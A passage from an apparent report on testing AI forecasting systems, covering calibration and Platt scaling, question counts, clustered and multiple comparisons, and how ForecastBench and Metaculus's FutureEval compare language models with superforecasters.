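A forecaster can pass all these tests without knowing anything about the questions. In the tournament described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, held in early 2026, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved as no. A bot that answered 33% every time would have had a single point on the curve, on the diagonal, and an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would have been 0.221, only a little better than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. A forecaster could have chosen a number close to 33% before the tournament, since about 70% of questions on the main Metaculus site resolve as no.

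Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. The most common repair is Platt scaling, which converts each forecast into log-odds, multiplies by a slope *a*, adds a constant *b*, and converts back:

log-odds(adjusted) = *a* × log-odds(original) + *b*

A slope above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it. The constant *b* raises or lowers all of them. The tester chooses the values that would have given the best log score on past forecasts, then applies them to new ones. For the 100 forecasts above, the best slope is about 1.45 with *b* at zero, which turns 70% into 77% and 90% into 96%. This improves the Brier score from 0.138 to 0.133.

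With a positive slope, the adjustment never changes the order of the forecasts, so it cannot improve discrimination. Fitting it also takes a decent number of resolved forecasts. The slope of 1.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 2.0, so the right slope may well be 1, in which case the model's forecasts needed no adjustment. A tester can also overestimate the gain. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tests its adjustment on each forecast after fitting it to all the others, but warns that the others can include forecasts on the same question from different dates. It is safer to hold out all the forecasts on that question.

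The same paper uses one slope for all questions but a separate constant for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources, with a penalty that keeps the constants small unless the data clearly support larger ones. A tester could treat AI-progress questions as another source, taking the slope from a model's general record and estimating only the constant from the few AI questions available.

### Do models hedge towards 50%?

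*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the asset manager Bridgewater. Ten agents, usually running OpenAI's o3, each search the news and give a probability, and a supervising agent investigates their disagreements. Alur and colleagues found that the models were too cautious, and say they often give a forecast of 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%. The researchers suspect the cause is training on human ratings of answers. Changing the prompts did little to reduce the caution.

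One of their examples is whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model worked out that the record had well over a 99% chance of surviving any given week, allowed for the coming Olympics, and then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". Another example is less convincing, because the model gave 60% to a rise in a corporate bond index that had historically risen in about 61% of months. The index did rise, but a single rise doesn't show that 60% was too low.

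On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues averaged ten forecasts per question and applied Platt scaling with a slope of √3 (about 1.73), which turns a 70% forecast into 81%. This improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When they fitted the adjustment to an older set of questions, the score was 0.1104. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Scaling improves a forecast only if it is on the correct side of 50%, and otherwise makes the forecast worse.

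It isn't clear how much of this hedging comes from the language models, because averaging also produces hedged forecasts. Suppose five forecasters each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each says 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all five pieces would be more confident. The slope of √3 comes from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts. Alur and colleagues found that a slope of 1.72 would have improved the superforecasters' median forecasts most. They found that the best slope for their own system was 2.27, so the models may add some hedging beyond what averaging produces.

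But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues more recently tried the same scaling on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with search, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), its Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This forecaster ran only once per question, with no averaging, which fits the explanation above, although the model and the questions were different too. Scaling can hurt about as much as it can help. If a perfectly calibrated model made the 100 forecasts in the table, scaling them with a slope of √3 would worsen its expected Brier score by about 0.0075, compared with the improvement of 0.0064 that Alur and colleagues found earlier.

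Yuan and colleagues got a bigger improvement by checking related forecasts against each other. For example, a model's probability that a FrontierMath score will exceed 50% must be at least as high as its probability for 60%, and a tester can check this before either question resolves. The researchers trained a small model to revise the forecasts on a group of related questions together, using the written reasoning behind them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Part of that gain probably came from running the forecaster more often, since averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%. Without the written reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. A revision like this can improve discrimination as well as calibration because it uses more information than the original probability.

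*AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that rescaling also helped bots in Metaculus tournaments, with Platt scaling improving their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions. But some of the bots' worst errors come from overconfidence. One bot gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic vice-presidential candidate by October 2024, because its news sources didn't mention that he was already the candidate. Among prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, those that capped their most extreme forecasts tended to score better. If a model hedges on ordinary questions but is badly overconfident when it misreads one, rescaling with a single slope cannot correct both errors.

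Rescaling can also bias a comparison with people. The same summary cites a backtest by Phan and colleagues on 177 Metaculus questions, in which rescaling improved a model's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The human crowd, whose forecasts were not rescaled, scored 0.0952, so the model beat it only after rescaling.

### How many questions it takes

The error-bar formula gives the number of questions needed for a calibration test. If a model assigns an 80% probability to each of 20 unrelated events, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 18 percentage points either way. The model could be perfectly calibrated if anywhere from 62% to 98% of the events happened. With 250 forecasts at 80%, the margin is about 5 percentage points. Halving the margin always takes four times as many questions. Each point on the calibration curve needs its own set of forecasts, so testing five points with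 250 forecasts each would take 1,250 questions.

Comparing two forecasters takes a different calculation. The tester gives both the same questions and subtracts one Brier score from the other on each. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired differences for language models, because a hard question hurts both forecasters and mostly drops out. The number of unrelated questions needed is:

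*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *d* is the true average difference and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences on single questions. The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

A difference of 0.02 is a reasonable target because it is about the size of the gaps between leading models and prediction markets. If we assume *s* is 0.15, the tester needs about 440 shared questions.

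| Assumed standard deviation of the differences | Questions to detect 0.02 | Questions to detect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 | 780 |
| 0.15 | 440 | 1,770 |
| 0.20 | 780 | 3,140 |

The tester can estimate *s* from a pilot round. It will be small for two models that use the same news and reason alike, and larger for a cautious model paired with a bold one. Forecasters who answer separate sets of questions need far more of them, about 1,570 each if each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

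Running a model many times is no substitute for more questions, because ten runs on 50 questions produce 500 forecasts but only 50 outcomes. Repetition is still worthwhile because single runs vary a lot. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1182 with one forecast per question and 0.1140 with the average of ten. The tester should average the runs for each question, then use the number of questions as the sample size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models to be 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a lead of one standard error looks like a lead of two, which is about the usual threshold for significance.

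### When one release settles ten questions

The 440 questions have to be unrelated, and AI-progress questions seldom are, because a single release can settle a whole cluster of them.

Statisticians describe this with a within-cluster correlation, which is 0 if the results in a cluster are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For clusters of *m* questions with correlation *r*, the required number of questions rises by a factor of:

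1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With ten questions per release and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the tester needs about 1,600 questions instead of 440. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the tester should estimate the real value from the score differences within each cluster. Collecting 1,600 questions would take about 160 releases, or eight years at 20 releases a year.

Each group of ten is therefore worth about 2.7 unrelated questions. Metaculus uses a rule of thumb that gives a similar answer. Each question in a group of *N* logically related questions gets a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so ten questions count as about 3.1. Metaculus's 15 questions on which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox would count as 3.75.

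Weights like these can change a ranking considerably. On a Metaculus leaderboard from September 2024, one bot rose from 13th to 6th after weighting. It had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as 1.5 questions. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered over 100 questions. Metaculus accepts that the weights are partly a matter of judgment and don't capture every connection between questions.

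A tester who doesn't want to choose weights can use the cluster bootstrap, which groups questions by the event that settled them and resamples whole groups to estimate the uncertainty. This method needs many groups. When Metaculus compared methods on a bot with only five weighted questions, ordinary resampling gave a 95% interval of −4 to 10 points for the bot's lead over professional forecasters. A t-test, which makes more allowance for small samples, gave −115 to 130. When a record covers only a handful of major releases, the wider kind of interval reflects the uncertainty better.

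### When the whole field speeds up

Grouping questions by release still doesn't account for the overall pace of progress, which affects every question. Suppose a forecaster thinks a fast year and a slow year are equally likely. Each of 100 milestones has an 80% chance of being reached in a fast year and a 20% chance in a slow one, so she correctly forecasts 50% for each.

In a fast year, about 80 of the 100 events happen. Her one point on the calibration curve is then at 80% instead of 50%, while the usual error bar extends only 10 points either way. The gap is six standard deviations, so the standard test rejects her calibration, although her forecasts were exactly right given what anyone could know. In a slow year, she would fail the test because her forecasts would look too high.

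The within-cluster correlation in this example is 0.36, so the 100 questions provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Adding questions about the same year hardly helps, because even a million would be equivalent to fewer than 2.8. The tester needs more years, or at least more periods in which the pace of progress could have differed. Few models stay in use that long, so this limit is harder to overcome than the shortage of questions.

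Recalibration can make her score worse. If the tester fits the constant *b* to the fast year, it will turn her 50% into 80%. If the next year is slow, her Brier score would then be 0.52 instead of 0.25. A slope learned from many topics seems safer to reuse than a constant learned from one year of AI progress, because the constant mostly reflects how fast that year was.

### A human record on 64 AI questions

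The same difficulty affects human records, such as the Metaculus community's Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes/no questions about AI. That score comes from an analysis of 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, published in May 2023 (Metaculus, 2023). Another analysis gave a less favourable figure of 0.237, but Metaculus said it relied on a small subset of the questions.

To check calibration, Metaculus drew 50% confidence intervals around the observed frequencies. About half of the intervals crossed the diagonal, as expected for a calibrated crowd. But with so few questions, the intervals are wide, and a moderately miscalibrated crowd could easily have produced the same result. Metaculus claimed only that it could not show from these data that the crowd was miscalibrated.

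Its simulation treated the 64 questions as unrelated, and a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. If the pace of AI progress had affected the outcomes of many questions together, the simulated scores would probably have varied more, and the real score would have been even less informative.

Metaculus also argued that 0.207 is far better than chance, which is more doubtful. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, again an assumption, the margin of error on 64 questions is about 0.05 either way. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is just inside that margin even before allowing for correlation between questions. The crowd probably did know something, but 64 questions are too few to show how much or whether its probabilities were biased. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered a further set of AI questions,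 but those results were also inconclusive. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports "very weak evidence of underconfidence" on the yes/no questions.

### Testing many forecasters at once

When a tester scores many models, some will do impressively well by luck. Metaculus gives the example of 100 fair coins, each tossed five times. About three will land heads every time, and a tester who looked only at those three might conclude that they were biased. Likewise, suppose 20 models are each exactly as good as a reference forecast. If the tester compares each model with the reference at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 64%.

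The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 comparisons needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it raises the number of questions needed from 440 to about 840, or to about 3,100 with the clusters described above.

Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many false hypotheses. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. It compares the *k*-th smallest of *m* p-values with 5% × *k*/*m* and rejects every hypothesis up to the last one that passes. If four models have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20, Bonferroni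 rejects one hypothesis, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg three.

The correction has to cover every test the tester ran, not just the ones that look interesting. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, runs every pairwise comparison and corrects for all of them. For 20 models, that is 190 comparisons, of which nine or ten would look significant by chance if all the models were equally good. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its spring 2026 tournament and tested 33 features of their bots against performance. Four had p-values below 0.05, but none was significant after correction.

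Picking the best model and then testing it on the same questions is a subtler form of the same mistake. With 440 questions and a standard deviation of 0.15, the luckiest of 20 equally good models should appear about 0.013 Brier points better than it is, if their errors are independent. When Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters, it avoids this by selecting the bot team on questions that only the bots answered, then making one planned comparison on the questions both groups answered. This comparison needs no correction, but it cannot include the questions used to pick the team.

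## Comparing models with superforecasters on questions still open

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, and Metaculus's tournament series, FutureEval, regularly test language models against elite human forecasters on questions that nobody can answer yet. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the people in both. How much that result shows depends on which AI systems competed, against which people, and on which questions.

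### Model, search tool or scaffold

The name "GPT-5.1" can refer to several different forecasters. The model can answer from just its training and the question text, with a search tool, or as one part of a scaffold that runs it many times. Scores also depend on the model's settings. Metaculus enters its own simple bots in FutureEval. Each bot searches the news, gives a model a standard prompt of about 30 lines, and combines five answers. In spring 2026, the GPT-5.1 bot with high reasoning effort beat the average Metaculus bot by 11.3 points per question, while the one with the standard setting beat it by 4.6. The high-effort version scored higher in all eight such pairs that Metaculus compared.

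*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two ForecastBench leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard is for models without any tools, and the Tournament leaderboard allows anything, including scaffolds. The Baseline is better for tracking how the models themselves improve, but someone who wants to rely on a system's forecasts needs the record of the whole system.

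Two early Tournament entries used very different scaffolds. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report that xAI gave its Grok model the question, web search and a programming tool, then averaged eight forecasts. The forecasting company Cassi had its system break each question into smaller ones, search for each, discard stale or irrelevant results, and combine forecasts from two OpenAI models. If the result differed a lot from the price on a prediction market, a model reviewed it and could change it. This review improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. It is sensible, but some of the resulting accuracy comes from the people who bet on the market.

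Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, as long as the scaffold runs on a leading model. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat an unscaffolded one by 5 to 11 points per question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month at the time, so that lead equals roughly six months to a year of progress. Luck probably inflates the lead, because the five bots were selected for their high scores.

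Scaffolds seem to matter more than they used to. One of Metaculus's simple bots came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best of them came only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered 39 developers, suggests this is because once everyone uses a leading model, most of the difference in performance comes from the scaffold. The nine-month figure also goes out of date quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, notes that several people in the field thought it too low, but in November the same blogger's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put the lag of general models at about six months.

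### One model against the median of a crowd

ForecastBench compares each AI entry with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results objected that this is unfair to a single model, because a crowd's median forecast is usually more accurate than an individual member's.

The advantage is easy to calculate for an average:

Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

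If three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens, they score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. Their average forecast is 70%, which scores 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts. The average forecast can therefore never score worse than the forecasters' average score, and it gains most when they disagree most. A median usually behaves similarly, but this isn't guaranteed.

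AI forecasts can also be pooled. In spring 2026, the top FutureEval bot alone finished 4.5 points per question behind the human team, while teams of two to ten bots finished about 2 points behind. Teams of more than ten did worse because they had to include weaker bots. Pooling repeated runs of one model helps less than pooling runs of different models if the repeated runs all make the same mistakes.

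A fair comparison would match one forecaster with another, or one group with another. The leading ForecastBench entries now combine several forecasts, so comparing them with the superforecasters' median is fairer than comparing a model on its own with that median.

### Models that retire before their questions resolve

Live tests can take months or years, as Paleka and colleagues warn. One ForecastBench question from September 2025 is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. If the answer is no, developers will probably have replaced, several times over, every model that answered the question before it resolves.

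Even short-term questions cause a lag between a model's release and its ranking. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new entry, because rankings based on fewer resolved questions are unreliable. In October 2025, the top model was GPT-4.5, which had come out in February, while GPT-5 was not yet ranked. In early 2026, one of the two AI entries tied for second place was a preview of Grok 4.20. xAI expected the full release to do better and may well have been right, but the ranking was based on the preview's forecasts.

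A rating for a model that is still available comes almost entirely from short-range questions. A tester can store an open model, whose files are public, and run it again later, but its knowledge will be out of date. The tester can also rate a series of models. If five successive versions in the same scaffold have been well calibrated on questions a year ahead, the sixth probably will be too. This is weaker evidence than a person's own record, because a new version can differ from the last in ways that a person usually doesn't change in a year.

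Scaffolds have the same problem. FutureEval lets developers change their bots during a season, so the model and prompts behind a name on its leaderboard may have changed between January and April. Metaculus keeps its own bots fixed for the whole season, which makes their records easier to interpret.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench issues 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling templates with public data such as economic statistics, share prices, conflict records and figures from Wikipedia. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These are often about one-off events, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or injure at least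 100 uniformed personnel by a given date.

The software finalizes the questions ten days before forecasts are due. It supplies the current value of each data series and, on the Tournament leaderboard, the current market price. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date. The software checks for new outcomes every night and updates the scores.

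Forecasters who entered in different months answered different questions, so ForecastBench estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that difficulty. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model with two main parts:

Brier score on a question = forecaster's effect + question's difficulty + chance

The model estimates both effects from all the scores together. It can compare forecasters with no questions in common if other forecasters link them. Here is a simplified example with one linking model:

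| Forecaster | Average score, 2024 questions | Average score, 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | not tested |
| Linking model | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| New model | not tested | 0.14 |

The superforecasters have the better raw score, 0.08 against the new model's 0.14 (lower is better). But the linking model did 0.06 worse on the 2026 questions than on the superforecasters' questions, so the adjustment treats the 2026 questions as 0.06 harder. The new model's adjusted score is 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08, the same as the superforecasters'. Both beat the linking model by 0.04.

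This works only if the linking model was equally skilled in both years. If 0.02 of its decline came from outdated knowledge, the questions were only 0.04 harder and the new model should have scored 0.10. Using an outdated linking model therefore makes newer models look better than they are. ForecastBench limits the problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Comparing 2024 with 2026 then requires a chain of linking models, and errors can build up along it. Supplying the current value of each data series probably reduces the effect of age, but it doesn't make up for all the newer information a model lacks.

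For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty is simply the market's own Brier score:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

Dominus (2026) works through the superforecasters' result in *The Copier Line*. They forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative score means they did better than the market. ForecastBench weights market and dataset questions equally, so these 57 questions count as much in the overall score as the 521 dataset questions they were also scored on.

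The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. However, a simulation can only include the problems its designers thought of.

### From a clear gap to parity

In Karger and colleagues' first comparison, on 200 questions that both people and models answered, the superforecasters clearly beat the best model (p < 0.001). By October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The median member of the public, who had ranked second to the superforecasters a year earlier, now ranked 22nd.

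GPT-4.5 owed much of its position to copying market prices. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported this and pointed to the Baseline leaderboard, where models don't see the prices, as a better guide to progress. They expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

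In early 2026, Grok's preview scored 0.102 and trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, which implies that they scored about 0.085. They had scored 0.081 in October with the same forecasts. ForecastBench keeps re-estimating how difficult questions are, so only scores from the same day are comparable. The problem continued after March, when the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that higher is better on this index and that the rankings stay the same. But the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, only because the pool of questions had become harder. Anyone who compared a new model's August index with the superforecasters' April index would have found a gap of several points that didn't exist.

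*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that a Cassi system now ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already matched them on dataset questions in May. In one-sided tests, the institute could not reject equal overall accuracy between the superforecasters and any of four AI systems. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

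Another 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that includes only dataset questions, where models have an advantage because they can look up a lot of data quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had warned in April that citing this leaderboard as evidence of parity was like grading a student only on the multiple-choice questions.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the two-year-old baseline. It does not appear to have published results by 5 December. Alexander, writing on 19 November after talking to people at the institute, still relied on the July finding.

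### A human baseline from July 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* responds to the July announcement. Its main objection is that the AI systems kept improving while the human side of the comparison stayed as it was on one day in July 2024. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute had listed the same problem among its own caveats, saying that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time".

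Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters, unlike those in the original tournament, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Working this way makes the human baseline too weak, but using the median of a group makes it too strong for a comparison with a single forecaster. Nobody has measured which effect is larger on ForecastBench.

Its objection to the questions is weaker. It points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, could be settled from a database and are nothing like the new geopolitical problems that clients bring. But the original tournament also needed questions with checkable answers, and a sports result can still be hard to forecast. The objection does show that the finding of parity applies to this mixture of questions and could change with a different one.

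Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence that AI lacks judgment. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters kept the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one success is little evidence of whether 100% was justified. The central bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen outcomes. It was also a backtest, although the newspaper took precautions against leakage.

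### Has anyone beaten the market?

Dominus's analysis of 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions partly answers Good Judgment's question about copying. It tested 527 entries against the market price. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The test was harder than Dominus suggests in describing this as a failure to beat the price that forecasters "were handed". The prompts contained the price from the day the question set was fixed, but the scores use the price from the day forecasts were due, ten days later, when traders had more information. On 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so a forecaster who improved on the older price by 0.005 would still have scored worse than the newer one. The institute told Dominus that the newer price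 is the right reference because Tournament entries have tools, and a system that can search the web can presumably look it up.

The correction also made it nearly impossible to detect a lone outstanding forecaster. Among 527 tests, a lone winner would need a p-value of about 0.0001, but Dominus estimated the p-values by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times, which cannot give a value below 0.0005. The finding that most entries lose to the market is solid, but the finding that none beats it means only that no entry clearly did so in these data.

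Two entries came close:

| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 version | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi can be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute had named Cassi in July because it was doing well on the same leaderboard, and most of the forecasts in the August test were probably already part of that record.

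The analysis also shows that giving ForecastBench's own simple models the price raises their typical score from 51.5 to 68.1 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% gives about 50. Submitting the price from the prompt unchanged would have scored 70.9, slightly better than these models did with it. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The superforecasters also had the prices, and some referred to them in their reasoning.

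These results are compatible with parity, since Cassi and the superforecasters could be equally good and both slightly better than the market. A more sceptical preprint by the forecasting group Vaticinus, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), concludes that leading models add almost no information to the market price, while superforecasters add much more. Its evidence on human forecasters comes from the same single round in 2024.

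ForecastBench's market results are weak evidence of how well a system would forecast questions with no active market, because it would have no price to start from. The 51.5 figure is too pessimistic a guide, because those simple models had no search tool either. About half the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, leaving even a very good forecaster little room to improve on the market.

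### FutureEval's shared questions

FutureEval needs no difficulty adjustment because it gives people and bots the same questions in the same week. The human team is made up of ten Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their past accuracy and clear explanations. They are not necessarily superforecasters in the original sense, but they are selected in a similar way.

In spring 2026, Metaculus randomly chose 100 of the bots' questions for the Pros, with some limits for scheduling, and could score 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked ten bots by their results on the other questions, then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes/no questions.

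The head-to-head score for each question is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the outcome / Pro team's probability for the outcome)

If the bots forecast a 60% chance of an event, the Pros forecast 75%, and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If it doesn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
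|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | see below |

A score of −20 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it about 41%. At −0.26, the bots' figure would be 49.9%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. The improvement since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784).

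The bots' progress across the series was uneven. For the first four seasons, they showed no clear improvement against the Pros, and Metaculus found the human lead in the second quarter of 2025 overwhelming (p = 0.00001). Most of the gap then disappeared in less than a year. In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes/no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small.

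The Pros look stronger when everyone is ranked individually. In spring, they took nine of the top ten places, and only two bots beat any of them. In summer, they took the top four places and six of the top ten. But each Pro could read nine colleagues' forecasts, so their forecasts were not fully independent. The ranking is also based on total points, so a bot that misses questions falls behind. Preseen-Chestnut came 15th in spring after answering only 71 of the 99 questions, although its average score would have put it fifth.

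Having many bots on a team is not an advantage by itself. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the best ten bots had been in 2024.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, also suggest that the gap is small. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes was leading the summer contest on 20 August, with AI systems in five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the leaderboard is public. Each contest has only about fifty questions, so the order at the top depends a lot on luck.

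### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

The p-value of 0.935 means that if bots and Pros were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear in 93.5% of such tournaments. It is not the probability that they are equally good. A test would also often give a p-value this high if one side were slightly better and the sample were too small to show it.

The 95% confidence interval for the summer result, calculated from the p-value, is roughly −6.6 to 6.1. This means that when the Pros give an outcome a 50% chance, the bots' typical forecast could be anywhere from about 47% to 53%. The data rule out a gap like the one in 2025, but not a modest advantage for either side.

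FutureEval's results show why a non-significant difference should not be taken as evidence that bots and Pros forecast equally well. The Pros' lead of 8.9 points in the fourth quarter of 2024 was not significant, but they won the next two seasons by 17.7 and 20.0 points.

To show that two forecasters are practically equal, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that all plausible differences are smaller. With a limit of 5 points, the spring result passes narrowly and the summer result fails because its interval is wider. With a limit of 3 points, neither passes. If scores varied as much as in the summer tournament, a new tournament would need about ten times as many shared questions to have a good chance of passing at 3 points.

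On ForecastBench, too, an entry with few resolved questions has a wide confidence interval, which makes it easier to be "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. The overlap doesn't rule out a small human lead.

### How close this comes to the original tournaments

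Both tests meet the most important condition of the original tournaments, which is that forecasters answer before the outcomes have happened. Outsiders also choose the questions, so the systems' developers cannot pick ones that suit their methods, just as the Good Judgment Project could not.

FutureEval comes closer to a fair comparison because everyone answers the same questions within three days, but it had only 99 shared questions in spring 2026. ForecastBench has far more questions, but it compares models with humans through a chain of estimates that starts in July 2024. A new superforecaster round would fix this for a while if the people and the leading AI systems answered the same questions on the same dates.

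Neither test measures how well forecasters revise their views, which superforecasters in the original tournament did often. ForecastBench takes each forecast once per round, and Metaculus (2026) says its normal FutureEval tournaments do not require updates. AI systems may be good at revising forecasts because they can keep checking the news every hour, but measuring this skill would require a separate test.

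The largest difference is persistence, because the volunteers' scores became ratings by holding up over time. Two of the AI systems in the Metaculus Cup's spring top ten, manticAI and laertes, were in the top ten again partway through the summer, as were two of the people. That is an encouraging start for the AI systems, but it covers only a few months, and their developers may have changed the underlying models in between.

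## Whether a good general record carries over to AI progress

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as elite human forecasters on mixed sets of questions, most of which aren't about AI. That accuracy may not carry over to predicting next year's AI benchmark scores. For now, human forecasters provide a better test of whether general accuracy carries over, because some had strong records before they forecast AI progress, and several years of their AI forecasts have resolved.

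### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts, including specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

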